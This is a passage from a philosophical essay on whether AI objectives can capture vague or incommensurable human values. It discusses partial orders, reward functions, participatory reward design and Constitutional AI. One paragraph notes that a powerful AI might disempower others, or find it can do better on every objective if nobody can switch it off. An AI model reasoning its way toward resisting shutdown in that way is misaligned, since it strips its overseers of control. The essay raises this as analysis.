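- If two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first is equally well off and better off than everyone in the second, the first is better.
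- Making existing people better off and adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.

Together, these conditions imply a cycle of populations in which each must be better than the next, or at least as good, so no ranking of all populations can satisfy every condition. Learning the ranking from human feedback doesn't help, because any complete ranking will violate at least one of them.

Eckersley proposes to leave some comparisons open. When a person declines to say which of two outcomes is better, he says, existing systems infer either that she doesn't know or that the two are about equally good. He adds a third possibility, that she is *torn* between objectives she can't trade off. A partial order can represent this because it can leave two outcomes unranked. Korinek and Balwit (2022), in *Aligned with Whom?*, reach a similar conclusion about social goals. They think a complete measure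 of social welfare can't be achieved in practice, and that developers should align systems with the partial ordering of social preferences they can establish.

At least two links in the circle must be open. If only one is open and all the others hold, transitivity settles the open comparison.

Eckersley also considers a system that assigns probabilities to complete rankings. If a circle has *n* links, every ranking breaks at least one of them. The probabilities of breaking each link therefore add up to at least 1, so at least one link has a probability of 1/*n* or more of being broken. With four links, some condition has at least a one in four chance of failing. Thomas's series of pleasures relied on similar arithmetic.

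The partial order represents indeterminacy naturally. The probabilities look more like uncertainty, and Eckersley says one could justify them by holding that there is a correct ranking we don't know. But he mentions Broome's theory of a vague neutral level as an example of the kind of theory he wants, and on that theory there is no correct level to discover. We could then read the probabilities as proportions of the admissible rankings. It would be determinate that one of the four conditions is false, but not which one.

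He ends with two conjectures. Powerful agents that are certain of an open-ended objective will almost always try to disempower others, and powerful agents with uncertain objectives will not, unless the others probably threaten a wide range of objectives. The second seems too hopeful if the uncertainty is only about details. A system that is unsure whether pleasure has a weight of 0.3 or 0.7 may find that it can produce more welfare on *every* weight if nobody can switch it off. Uncertainty protects people only if leaving them in control does better on some of the possible objectives.

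### Doesn't every system have to break ties?

Defenders of a single reward function can reply that any system that acts has to break ties. Mara has to decide by Friday, and so does a system acting for her. Using a partial order postpones the arbitrary choice that a reward function makes in advance.

In *The Specification Trap*, Spizzirri (2026) accepts this premise and draws a pessimistic conclusion. He follows Isaiah Berlin in holding that some human values have no common measure, so there are no correct weights to find. A system can keep a list of options, none of which is better than another in every respect, but it has to pick one when it acts. It can use a hidden weighting, which brings back the common measure. It can pick arbitrarily, which Spizzirri says abandons the claim to be aligned with human values. Or it can ask a person each time, which isn't practical at scale and only records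 what the person chose, not what she ought to have chosen.

The objection to arbitrary picking is too strong. If it is indeterminate whether A or B is better for Mara, a system that picks A by tossing a coin hasn't gone against her welfare, as it would have by picking something clearly worse for her. Arbitrary choice is a failure of alignment only if there was a right answer, and Spizzirri thinks there wasn't one.

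But the reply on behalf of reward functions is weaker than it seems, because entering a weight settles more than tossing a coin does. A coin toss between A and B settles one choice. A weight of 0.5 also settles every comparison between any two years that Mara or anyone else might have, including E, which nobody was thinking of at the time. If millions of people use the system, it resolves the same open question in the same direction for all of them. Someone who tosses a coin also knows that the question was open, whereas the reward function gives the system no way to distinguish E's two-point lead over A, which is worth mentioning to Mara, from A's lead over C, which is not. A system with a set of weights could act if every weight favours the same option, and otherwise ask. Eckersley suggests a similar rule for probabilities, which is to take the option most likely to be best if it leads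 by a large enough margin, and otherwise to ask for supervision.

Asking is useful because it lets the person whose life is affected make the arbitrary choice, not because it uncovers a weight that already existed. Eckersley's other suggestions for a torn agent include doing nothing, choosing at random, looking for a clearly better option and doing research to break the tie. Research helps only with ignorance, so a designer has to know whether she faces ignorance or vagueness before she can choose from his list.

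One advantage of a fixed reward is that, with the weight at 0.5, a system never ends up worse off by swapping A+ for B and then B for A. To get this protection without imposing one weight on everybody, a designer might let the system pick either way at first, provided that its later choices fit the same weight. This rule is hard to express as a reward. Suppose the only admissible weights are 0.3 and 0.5, and Mara has to choose between A and B in each of two years. Choosing A twice is best at 0.5, choosing B twice is best at 0.3, and a mixture is best at neither. No yearly rewards can put both consistent plans above both mixtures, because A followed by A beats A followed by B only if A has the higher reward in the second year, and B followed by B beats B followed by A only if B does.

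Abel and Ho restate a general theorem of this kind from 2021, that no reward function that looks only at the latest state can express certain divisions of policies into good and bad. According to Bowling and colleagues, such goals violate their fifth axiom, which requires that adding a first step not reverse the preference between what follows. The standard repair is to give the system a record of its earlier choices and let the reward depend on it. Alternatively, the designer could draw a random weight for each user and keep it fixed. These weights would be arbitrary, however, and a system with a weight of about 0.5 would still direct its user to a year of non-stop entertainment.

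### Who should settle what is open?

If no measurement can supply the missing weight, someone has to choose it. Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) discuss who should do so and how in *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*. They think that debates about safe AI suffer from vagueness in how systems are specified, and that mathematics alone cannot remove it. They distinguish normative uncertainty, about features of the environment that a system could learn, from normative indeterminacy, where no prior standard or consensus exists.

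Dobbe and colleagues match three accounts of vagueness with three habits in AI research. People who treat vagueness as ignorance try to learn human preferences from behaviour. People who think the world itself is vague emphasise that values are plural, and may refuse to let a system be built. People who think vagueness lies in language accept that words like "fair" are fuzzy, and look for tools that produce equitable outcomes. Dobbe and colleagues find each response incomplete. They want developers to set up channels for affected people to object, and to treat dissent as a sign that the specification needs to change.

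The first pairing, between Williamson's account of vagueness and preference learning, is loose. On Williamson's account, the hidden boundary of a vague word is unknowable, so watching what people do would not reveal it. Preference learning fits the simpler idea that there is a fact about what people want and that enough data will show it. Dobbe and colleagues also use "indeterminacy" partly to mean a lack of agreement, but Mara's ache would still be a borderline case of suffering even if everyone agreed that it was one. Their proposal survives both criticisms, because if nobody can discover the right weight, somebody has to choose one, and the people who will live with the result have a good claim to take part.

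One way to involve people is to let each person define the vague term. In *Democratizing Reward Design for Personal and Representative Value-Alignment*, Blair, Larson and Law (2024) asked 21 people to define "respectful" behaviour for an agent that picks apples on a small grid next to other agents' orchards. A chat system showed each person examples of the agent's behaviour, guessed what their judgements depended on, and suggested other features, such as whether the agent stole apples or helped to pick up garbage. It then built a reward model for that person. Definitions differed widely, and the system captured them significantly more accurately than the baselines. A second study, with nine people, dealt with ethical decisions by self-driving cars.

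Personal reward models prevent a majority's idea of respect from overriding everyone else's, but they do not remove the vagueness within one person's idea. The chat system looks for the cases about which its model is most uncertain, asks the person about them, and repeats this until the uncertainty falls below a set level. If a case is borderline for her, she has to choose an answer. Choosing may be a perfectly good way for her to make the word more exact, but the model records her decision as what she already meant.

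### Principles in vague words

Developers can also write the principle in ordinary language and leave its vague words undefined. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) reports that researchers compared models trained on relatively detailed principles with models trained on a single one, roughly that the AI should do what is "good for humanity". The single principle worked surprisingly well, producing a model that was quite well aligned and better at detecting harmfulness than one trained on human feedback. More specific principles gave better control over the particular behaviour they addressed.

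A model can follow a vague principle because it fills in the meaning from its training data. This is desirable in clear cases, since people's use of "harm" settles them. In borderline cases, the model still has to answer or decline, and its training will have inclined it one way or the other. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* warns that the result may favour perspectives that are common in the data, and that this is difficult to detect before people start using the system. The vague principle then produces a fairly definite pattern of behaviour without anyone having chosen where the line goes, whereas the designer who entered 0.5 left a number that others can read and dispute.

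Spizzirri adds that principles such as "be helpful and harmless" state a conflict without resolving it. Even if both words were exact, the model would still need a rule for how much help justifies how much harm. A written principle can leave open both what counts as harm and how much harm is justified, but training settles both at once. It may therefore be impossible to tell from the model's behaviour whether it classified a case as harmless or as harmful but worth it.

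When courts apply vague rules to hard cases, they publish their reasons, and later courts can follow or overrule their decisions. Courts can also refuse to apply a rule because it is too vague. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) cites *Coates v. City of Cincinnati* (1971), in which the US Supreme Court held that a ban on "annoying" assemblies was unconstitutionally vague. A reward model that scores answers for harmfulness can't reject its standard as too vague. It gives a borderline answer a number, and training uses that number to push the system towards or away from similar answers.
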